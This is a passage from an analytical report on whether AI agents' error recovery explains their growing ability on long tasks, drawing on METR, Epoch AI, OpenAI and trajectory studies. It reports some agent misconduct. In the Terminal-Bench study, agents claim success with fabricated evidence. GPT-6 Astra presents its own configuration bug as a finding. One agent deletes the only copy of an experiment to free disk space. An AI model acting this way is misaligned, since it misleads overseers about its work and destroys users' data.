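The two models also worked in different scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. Because o1 had seemed to struggle with tools and feedback, the researchers gave it a scaffold that had the model propose six commands and score each of them, then ran the one with the highest score. Choosing among six options could by itself make an agent less likely to repeat a failed command, so some of the improvement may come from the scaffold.

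The paper also describes individual runs on a task that involved debugging a small amount of Python code. A version of GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, tried many times to fix the resulting syntax errors, then gave up. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet first added code in the wrong place. Its attempts to move the code with a text-editing command led to indentation errors and duplicated methods, so it rewrote the whole file from scratch. The model of error correction describes this kind of recovery, including repairs that add errors, but a few chosen examples can't show how common it is.

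METR's tasks make recovery easier than much real work does. Very few of them penalize a single mistake the way chess does, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. Kwa and colleagues avoided tasks with that kind of penalty, partly to limit the cost of timing people. An agent that gets better at repairing errors will gain more on METR's tasks than on work where errors are often permanent.

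### The argument that time horizons will become infinite

Some forecasters expect growth in time horizons to be superexponential, meaning that each doubling comes sooner than the last. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He says that reliably noticing and correcting mistakes is perhaps one of the biggest parts of doing long tasks well.

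Lifland's first argument starts from the claim that AI will eventually outperform the best human experts at essentially every task. Such an AI would succeed almost every time, however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to speed up before such an AI arrived. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument. It can't be used to predict when growth would speed up, because it would hold even if steady doubling continued for another century first.

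The second argument, which bears more directly on error correction, is that an AI has to learn many separate skills to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few new ones to get from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. An AI that can do 100-year tasks can already plan, judge its progress and correct its errors over a very long period. Any improvement in these general skills also helps at many points within a long task. Lifland admits that this intuition is hard to state rigorously.

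In the forecasting model, one number determines how much growth speeds up. It is the ratio between the effort that each doubling takes and the effort that the previous one took. The forecasters measure effort by the growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. At a ratio of 0.9, if the first doubling takes one unit of effort, an infinite number of doublings takes only ten:

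1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If effort grew steadily, the next doubling took 3.6 months, and each later doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before, the horizon would become infinite in three years. At a ratio of 0.99 it would take 30 years, and at a ratio of 1 it would never happen. Lifland gives about a 90% chance that the ratio is below 1, but considers a wide range of values possible.

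Under the recovery model, past data may not settle whether task length will grow exponentially or faster. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 2% while its recovery rate rises from 70% to 80% in a year, which lengthens its tasks from 115 steps to 173. If the recovery rate keeps gaining ten percentage points a year, the length reaches 346 steps a year later and becomes infinite the year after that. But the same improvement is also a one-third cut in the share of errors the agent fails to correct, from 30% to 20%. If that share keeps falling by a third each year, the length grows exponentially, to 260 steps and then 390.

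Agents could also handle longer tasks by checking their work more times. If each check catches 80% of the remaining errors, one check reduces a 2% error rate to 0.4% and a second reduces it to 0.08%, so each extra check makes the 50% length five times longer. Seven checks would be enough for a task of a million steps. This works only if each check can catch errors that the others missed, and a model that rereads its own work may overlook the same mistake every time.

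*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how researchers used error correction to complete a task of that length without a mistake. Their method requires someone to define the steps in advance, and they leave open how an AI could find the best way to divide up a task itself. The result shows that error correction can keep up with mistakes over a million steps when the plan is known, but finishing an unfamiliar project of that length would be a much greater achievement.

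Critics reply that no real agent will correct every error. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if there is any chance of an unrecoverable error, an agent will make one on a long enough task. The recovery formula is consistent with this, since 0.69/(*e*(1 − *r*)) is infinite only when *e*(1 − *r*) is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any constant chance of an unrecoverable error.

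People have the same limitation, so an AI could outperform them at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people who attempted their tasks. They consider this figure too low, partly because the way they paid people encouraged them to give up early on hard tasks. Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time a person would take if they always finished eventually. This definition in effect assumes people can recover from any error, given enough time.

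The LessWrong post also points out that long tasks are harder as well as longer. If agents fail because they cannot find a solution, more capable models could remove that barrier, and growth could be superexponential until random errors became the main limit. If agents already fail mainly through random errors, exponential growth should continue, according to the post. In the interview that The Transcript Desk edited, Barnes and Rein say that on almost all tasks a given model either always succeeds or always fails. Like the sharp split in GPT-5's results, this favours the explanation that agents cannot find a solution, though it could also mean that models make the same uncorrected mistake on every attempt.

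In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview from September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said "we still don't really know" whether growth in time horizons was superexponential. Rein tentatively guessed that horizons were doubling every four months, faster than before but still exponentially. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for superexponential growth eventually, but adds that there is little data on how strong it will be and that the AI Futures forecasts are highly sensitive to this.

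In the LessWrong post, changing the ratio from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Other disputed parts of the forecast matter less. The blogger titotal examined the original version at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. According to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the main correction would have delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

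Lifland told AXRP that the forecasters set the ratio mostly by intuition, with some weight on how well it fits past data. The theory makes the testable prediction that as agents get better at long tasks, their success rate should fall less steeply with task length. Lifland says this may not have started yet. The lack of such a change would not be evidence against error recovery in general, because agents that corrected a larger share of their errors at every task length would have longer horizons without a flatter curve on METR's logarithmic scale.

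## The view that recovery works only where feedback is quick and clear

An agent can correct an error only if it finds out about it. On the third view, the recovery rate *r* therefore depends on the task as much as on the agent. When a task exposes mistakes quickly, as a failing test does, agents correct most of them and can finish much longer tasks. On other tasks, they are nearly as vulnerable to errors as a model that answers a logic puzzle in one go. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes close to this position. METR found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program or searching for security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment.

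The agent in the earlier example goes wrong on 2% of productive steps. If it corrects 80% of its errors when it can run tests but only 10% when it can't, the recovery formula gives a 50% length of 173 steps with tests and 38 without. The latter is only slightly more than the 34 steps it would manage with no recovery.

Most work mixes steps that give feedback with steps that don't. With the same error rate, an agent that corrected 95% of its errors on both kinds of step would have a 50% length of 693 steps. If a tenth of its steps gave no feedback and it never corrected the errors it made on them, the length would fall to 239.

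### Four obstacles to recovery

Sometimes an error produces no signal. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at Epoch AI, a research group, gave models some of their own work. When they asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Charting software doesn't check whether a chart is easy to read, so no error message appeared. In the recovery model, the chance of repair *c* is close to zero in such cases unless the agent looks for the fault itself.

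A signal can also come late. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is slow to confirm. By the time a poor choice becomes obvious, much of the later work may depend on it. If an agent makes an error on one productive step in 50, and each error causes a two-step detour, the detours add 4% to the work. If the agent had to redo 50 steps after each error, the work would double.

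An agent can misread an ambiguous signal even when it arrives in time. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the tested models' output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that the agent presented these missing answers, which were evidence of its mistake, as a key finding about what the models could do.

The last obstacle to recovery is that some actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to every customer instead of to one colleague. Complaints within minutes make the mistake clear, but the agent can't take the emails back, so the chance of lock-in *l* is close to one despite the quick, clear feedback. An agent can prevent such errors only by checking before it acts, which lowers its error rate but doesn't change its recovery rate.

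### Messiness in METR's 2025 paper

When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, meaning those without clear feedback loops or where the agent has to seek out the information it needs. They then scored METR's longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, chosen to capture differences between hard real-world work and benchmark tasks. The factors include whether a task is new to the agent, whether it limits some resource, and whether its environment changes during the work. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on those with higher messiness scores.

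However, agents improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If better recovery had driven the improvement, and recovery needed clear feedback, agents should have improved faster on the less messy tasks.

This is a weak test of the view, because the list combines missing feedback with other difficulties. For example, a new kind of problem may be hard even when every mistake produces an error message. The task set also left out the messiest work, because a program had to be able to score every task.

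A task that is easy to score doesn't always give the agent much feedback. For example, a hidden set of tests can grade a finished program without the agent seeing the result. Researchers who call a task "verifiable" usually mean that a program can check the final answer, but recovery depends on what the agent can learn while it is still working.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

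In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also used LMCA, a set of rated conceptual arguments, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September.

Missing feedback during the task can't fully explain why the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, because people get no error messages either. Scoring one argument is also a short task, with few chances for errors to build up. A more likely explanation is that the models' first judgments were worse, which in the recovery model means a higher *e* rather than a lower *r*.

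Poor judgment can also make good feedback useless. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that picks the wrong measure can get an immediate, exact score after every change and still move further from what its user wants.

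METR (2026) described a similar contrast in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It is harder to tell how quickly agents are improving at judgment, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

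### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. Without human help, the agents finished 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

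If feedback were the main influence, the opposite result would be more likely. Inference code either runs or crashes, and an engineer can time it within minutes. Deciding whether a training run is healthy often means interpreting noisy measurements. The coding tasks were probably just harder or longer. But inference code can also contain silent errors, such as a small numerical mistake that makes a model's answers slightly worse, so these figures don't rule out the feedback explanation.

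An earlier OpenAI report, from September, found that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Success after a person points out a mistake doesn't count as recovery by the agent. But some interventions may have had nothing to do with mistakes, for example if a researcher granted a permission or changed the goal.

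The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Missing feedback should do the most harm on work that is hard to judge, so leaving out these tasks could make agents look better than they are.

### Staff work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models against the standard it expects of its employees. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

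Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Missing feedback could explain part of this shortfall. A draft article doesn't fail a test, so nothing prompts a model to write another, and a model that submits its first attempt can't recover from the errors in it. But a second draft helps only if the model can judge which draft is better. Otherwise it would need someone to point out what was wrong.

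Epoch had also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Greater accuracy can therefore make a task manageable without any error recovery.

### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

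Naam blames much of the gap on task selection. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which favors problems with clear-cut answers. In a note for METR, a main author of its paper accepts part of this, pointing out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance.

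Selection affects the company data too. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat even as the agents got better, which might explain some of the slow growth that Naam found.

Critics also object that the long horizons in Naam's comparison are estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and that METR did not measure them directly. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. This matters little for the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the estimates to the models behind each company's data. It matters more for a second comparison, with the best models available on 1 September, which gives an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure.

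A further objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, for instance because the data they need does not exist. This can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, and success otherwise follows Ord's half-life curve, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon is then 3.7 times shorter than if every task were possible. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is 18 times shorter, and at 20% there is no 80% horizon.

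Impossible tasks have much less effect on the 50% horizon, which is only about 1.3 times shorter when 15% of tasks are impossible. But a large gap remains at 50% too. OpenAI's figure of 46% for tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a sixteenth of the working week that METR reports for the best models.

Much of this remaining gap could arise because the two horizons are measured in different people's working time. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's own coding tasks, which outside contractors took five to 18 times longer to finish than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and projects, so a job that takes them two and a half hours might take a skilled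 outsider between 12 and 45 hours, a range that includes METR's working week. The ratio comes from one small set of tasks, but it shows that a sixteenfold gap could arise without any difference in feedback.

### Missing feedback or harder tasks

Missing feedback could produce a gap as large as Naam's only under extreme conditions. If agents had the same error rate on benchmarks and at work, a 33-fold gap would require them to correct at least 97% of their errors on benchmarks and none at work. Differences in context, impossible tasks and a higher error rate on unfamiliar work would each reduce the required difference in recovery.

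Feedback may matter more during training than while the agent is working. In an analysis of recent progress, Epoch AI suggests that some tasks suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. Progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. An agent trained this way would make fewer errors in programming than in research planning even if it never corrected any. Benchmark results alone can't distinguish this effect of training from better recovery, because agents would do best on verifiable work under either explanation. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same model the same task with and without feedback.

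On current evidence, agents do worse where feedback is poor, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from failure to recover from errors. There is less support for the stronger claim that agents without clear feedback are nearly as vulnerable to their own errors as a model doing closed-form deduction. Agents' steady improvement on METR's messier tasks and their progress in designing evaluations both count against that claim.

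Even if agents were equally successful with and without feedback, people would still find them less useful where results are hard to check, because users who can't run a test have to trust results they might otherwise discard. According to the note for METR, some tasks that are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On Ord's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 98% only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

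### The questions that divide the three views

The three views differ on how common correction is, whether it causes success, how it affects success rates as tasks get longer, and how much of the growth in time horizons it explains.

| Question | Errors compound | Recovery multiplies task length | Recovery needs quick, clear feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common is correction? | Too rare to matter much on long tasks | Common, including in successful runs | Common where errors are visible, rare elsewhere |
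| Does it cause success? | Seldom, since success depends mainly on avoiding errors | Yes, many runs would fail without it | Yes, but only if the agent learns of the error in time to undo it |
| How does success fall with task length? | As fast as the per-step error rate predicts | More slowly than that rate predicts | Slowly on tasks with good feedback, steeply on others |
| How much of the growth does it explain? | Little, because lower error rates account for it | A large share, because horizons grew faster than error rates fell | A large share on tasks like METR's, little on work without clear feedback |

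## How often successful agent runs contain corrected errors

Success rates don't show whether agents avoided errors or corrected them, so researchers have also read agents' runs step by step. In one large study of agents working in a computer terminal, 71% of successful runs contained at least one corrected error. Other studies report shares from under a third to 100%, depending on what they count. The 71% figure suggests that correction is common enough to matter on long tasks, but it doesn't mean that agents correct most of their errors.

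### Corrected errors in terminal work

The 71% comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*. They studied runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as setting up a shared folder with the right permissions. A run passes only if the computer's final state satisfies the task's tests. They ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with each of three scaffolds, and collected 1,794 usable runs on 89 tasks, with more than 63,000 steps. Of these runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed, with success rates between 19% and 45% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

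Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, with supporting evidence, and human annotators then read the whole run and decided every label. Two people independently annotated each failed run. Their agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhao and colleagues don't report agreement for the successful runs, which the 71% is based on.

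In about 433 of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. The other 29% contained no observable mistake. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a recovery attempt stops once it succeeds but can otherwise continue until the run ends.

Error messages and other signs of trouble appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. The 92% must refer to runs that had a signal, since only 74% of successful runs did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

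The definitions account for part of this gap. A successful run has no lock-in, so a response counts whenever it comes. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and the first visible sign of the error often comes after lock-in. Similar signal rates also don't mean the signals were equally useful, because a late, ambiguous message counts the same as an early, clear one.

### How failed runs become unrecoverable

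For each failed run, the annotators marked the error they judged decisive. They also marked lock-in and the first visible sign of that error.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign of the error | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and in 39% of failed runs there was no gap. But in 239 runs, a fifth of the total, the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

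In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing. If such a search finds nothing, the agent stays in the folder where it started and gets no error message. GPT-5 assumed it was now inside the repository.

At step 6 the agent tried to create a new branch in Git and then started building the site in the wrong folder. The annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. The published record shows no output from it, although Git normally prints an error when run outside a repository. The agent then spent 16 steps writing the pages. Nothing went visibly wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to Git and got an error message that the folder was not a repository.

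A single command to print the current folder's name would have revealed the mistake at step 3. At step 23, the agent could in principle still have moved the finished pages into the repository. Lock-in therefore means only that the annotators saw no successful correction after that point, not that recovery was impossible.

A visible signal can also mislead an agent. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a folder using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed because `sudo` was not found, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually created the folder in the wrong place and checked the access rules there. Its home folder belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably already had the permission it needed.

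Zhao and colleagues call both kinds of mistake epistemic, meaning that the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Such errors were decisive in 57.9% of failed runs. The most common type, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles outside the agent's control for 9.4%. If these labels are right, a quick check could have prevented many of the failures without a more knowledgeable model.

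After lock-in, most agents kept working. The table shows what they mainly did.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
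| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent that repairs the wrong problem has already noticed an error, so it needs a better diagnosis rather than another warning. Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, often alongside other behaviour, which makes it more widespread than the table indicates. In 84% of those runs it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

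Outside observers also struggle to catch these failures in time. A run can look healthy to anyone who doesn't compare it closely with the task's requirements. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs up to a certain step and judge whether lock-in had happened. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it recognised only 18.2% of the runs that had locked in. Giving it the task's main requirements raised that share to 28.8%.

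### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

The 71% figure is the share of successful runs that contain a correction. It can differ greatly from the recovery rate *r*, which is the share of errors that agents correct.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes five. Four of the successful runs contain one corrected error each, and the fifth contains no errors. Each failed run contains four uncorrected errors. A correction appears in 80% of the successful runs, but the agent corrected only four of its 24 errors, or 17%.

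Now suppose a better agent completes nine of the ten tasks. Eight of these runs contain no errors, and the ninth contains nine errors, all of which the agent corrects. The failed run contains one uncorrected error. The agent has corrected 90% of its errors, but only 11% of its successful runs contain a correction. An agent can therefore have a low recovery rate even if many of its successful runs contain corrections, or a high recovery rate even if few do.

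Zhao and colleagues' counts suggest that roughly 27% of runs with an error succeeded. This estimate assumes that all 1,184 failed runs contained an error, as did about 433 successful ones. Corrections were common among successful runs, but most runs with an error still failed.

### Errors in desktop and web tasks

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. The agents corrected 725 of these errors, or 52%. In most of the runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked from screenshots on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in browsers and desktop applications. In the other 273 runs, GPT-5 worked on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites.

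Two language models independently proposed errors, and three researchers checked every label. For each error, the annotators specified what the agent would have to achieve for the error to count as corrected. In one run, an agent looking for a flight from Seattle typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened the airline's website and resumed the search. This counts as a recovery whether or not the agent later found the right flight.

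The agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors on the desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). The web tasks used a different model and scaffold, so this difference doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to correct. The web records also lacked screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm recoveries.

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 corrected 60.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. On tasks where all three made errors, the figures were 43.8%, 52.7% and 64.4%, so easier tasks don't explain Sonnet 4.5's lead. Judging progress between model generations also requires knowing how many errors each model made.

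The models also recovered on different tasks. Duan and colleagues looked at shared tasks on which at least one model made errors and corrected them all. Just one model did so on 52.9% of these tasks, and all three did on 7.8%. If the task alone determined whether an agent could recover, the models would have recovered on the same tasks far more often.

Recovery was usually quick, taking a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but correction times varied more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators could not identify when the agent recognised its error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages without learning anything new, and then choose the right product. Such cases count as recoveries even though the agent may never have diagnosed a mistake.

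After recovering from one error, agents often made another. They corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. When an agent corrected two errors of the same type, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. But some types of error are easier to correct than others. An agent that has corrected one typing mistake has shown that it can handle typing mistakes, so it would probably correct the next one even if it had learned nothing from the first.

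Correcting every error went with a much higher chance of completing the task. The comparison covers 727 runs that contained at least one error.

| Errors corrected in the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Correcting only some errors brought no apparent benefit, as the recovery model predicts if one uncorrected error is enough to ruin a run. However, a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one. The runs with partial recovery may therefore have involved harder tasks, which could hide a benefit.

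The model is too simple to explain the other figures. About a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so some uncorrected errors were harmless. 40% of the runs in which the agent corrected every known error still failed, perhaps because the annotators missed an error or because the agent couldn't do the rest of the task. Experiments are needed to determine whether correction causes success, since errors may also be easier to correct on tasks that the agent would have completed anyway.

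### Other studies of coding agents

A stricter definition of error gives a lower figure than Zhao and colleagues' 71%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench (real software bugs from GitHub, scored by tests) and 102 on biological data analysis. Agents went on to solve the task in 343 of the runs that contained a mistake, or 30.5% of them. The paper's other counts imply about 1,150 solved runs in total, so about 30% of successful runs contained a mistake.

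The two studies took many of their terminal runs from the same public collection, so their different definitions of an error probably explain much of the gap. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it changes something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. This definition excludes many small slips, such as a mistyped command that the agent fixes on the next turn.

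They also count any solved run with a mistake as a recovery, whether or not the agent corrected anything. In one run scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The tests did not check for this mistake, and the agent never corrected it.

Agents solved the task after a first mistake in 72% of SWE-bench runs but only 19% of Terminal-Bench runs. On SWE-bench, agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often revealed it. Across all tasks, agents noticed a mistake without such feedback in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than on the scaffold.

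This fits the view that recovery needs clear feedback, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. Terminal commands also return error messages, and the two benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the kinds of mistakes they tend to produce. The researchers describe their findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional.

Older work on SWE-bench mostly counted failed edits. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of the same name, found a failed edit in 113 of the 286 runs that solved their task. That is 39.5%, although the paper reports 31.5%. After a failed edit, the agent had a 57.2% chance of eventually making a successful one. An edit that goes through can still contain the wrong fix, so these figures cover recovery from only a narrow class of very visible errors.

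Errors and inefficiency in an agent's runs are also a poor guide to its ability. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found more failed edits and reversals in unsuccessful runs than in successful ones. In an extreme case, an agent repeated the same kind of text replacement 183 times until it reached its cost limit. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded more often than weaker models, showed more inefficient patterns overall, probably because it explored more.

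Run length is similarly hard to interpret. Hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so a long failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got stuck trying to recover. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench and found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. But according to Zhao and colleagues, Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs and found that this relationship reverses once task difficulty is held constant.

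*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) gives a much bleaker figure, attributing 56% of failures (18 of 32) to agents that did not attempt to recover. The failed runs came from a GPT-4 agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. However, the paper's table lists the same 18 runs as reaching the iteration limit without progress, which doesn't mean the agent didn't try to recover. Joshi also limited some runs to one or two iterations, leaving the agent little chance to respond to an error.

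Agents can also fix an error and still fail the task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested agents on business spreadsheets. When MiniMax M2.5 hit an error while building a financial model, it fixed at least one error in 47% of cases but produced a correct result in only 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error about as often, in 50% of cases, but produced a correct result in 45%. In the controlled tests of *SecondChance* (2026), most corrections lasted to the end of the run, but agents later reversed some of them.

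Most models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on multi-stage programming tasks. These agents seldom recovered after failing a stage. They passed only 14.1% of stages that followed a failed one, compared with 70.2% of stages that followed a passed one.

This contrast probably overstates how much damage one failure does. The figures combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard tasks, so a failed stage is also a sign that the model is likely to find the next one difficult. They don't count the errors agents corrected within a stage, so they can't be compared with the 71% for terminal work.

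### Why the figures cannot be pooled

Some of the highest recovery rates come from the broadest definitions of recovery. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports a recovery rate of 100% for three models with full web access. It counts a recovery whenever a tool fails and the assistant still produces a final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Terminal Agents* that, on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recovered from errors in 79.9% of the episodes in which it tried to. The figure therefore excludes errors that the agent never noticed. On a benchmark of longer programming tasks, the same agent recovered in 67.8% of such episodes but solved only 23.8% of the tasks.

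| Study | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Successful runs that contain a corrected error | 71% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that the agent corrects | 54.8% desktop, 32.8% web |
| Rahman and colleagues | Runs with a mistake that still solve the task | 30.5% |
| Bin and colleagues | Episodes with a recovery attempt in which it succeeds | 79.9% |
| *MuninAI* | Queries with a tool failure that still get an answer | 100% |

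These numbers can't be meaningfully averaged because they are shares of different things. Even studies that measured the same share would be hard to combine if their runs differed in length, because an agent has more chances to make errors in a longer run.

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each fixed the same software bug in all five attempts, but Opus averaged 62.4 actions and Sol averaged 15. If each model went wrong on 2% of its actions and corrected every error, about 72% of Opus's successful runs would contain a correction, compared with 26% of Sol's, even though the models would have the same accuracy and recovery rate.

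The recovery model gives the general relationship. In a successful run, the agent either got each productive step right the first time, which has probability 1 − *e*, or got it wrong and repaired it, which has probability *er*. Among successful runs with *n* productive steps, the share that contain at least one correction is therefore

1 − ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *e*(1 − *r*)))^*n*

If an agent errs on 5% of the steps in a 30-step task and corrects 80% of its errors, 71% of its successful runs will contain a corrected error, the same share as in the terminal study. The share is also 71% for an agent that errs on 9.5% of steps and corrects only 40% of its errors. But the first agent would complete 74% of such tasks, and the second only 17%. We therefore can't tell from the 71% alone whether agents are good at recovery.

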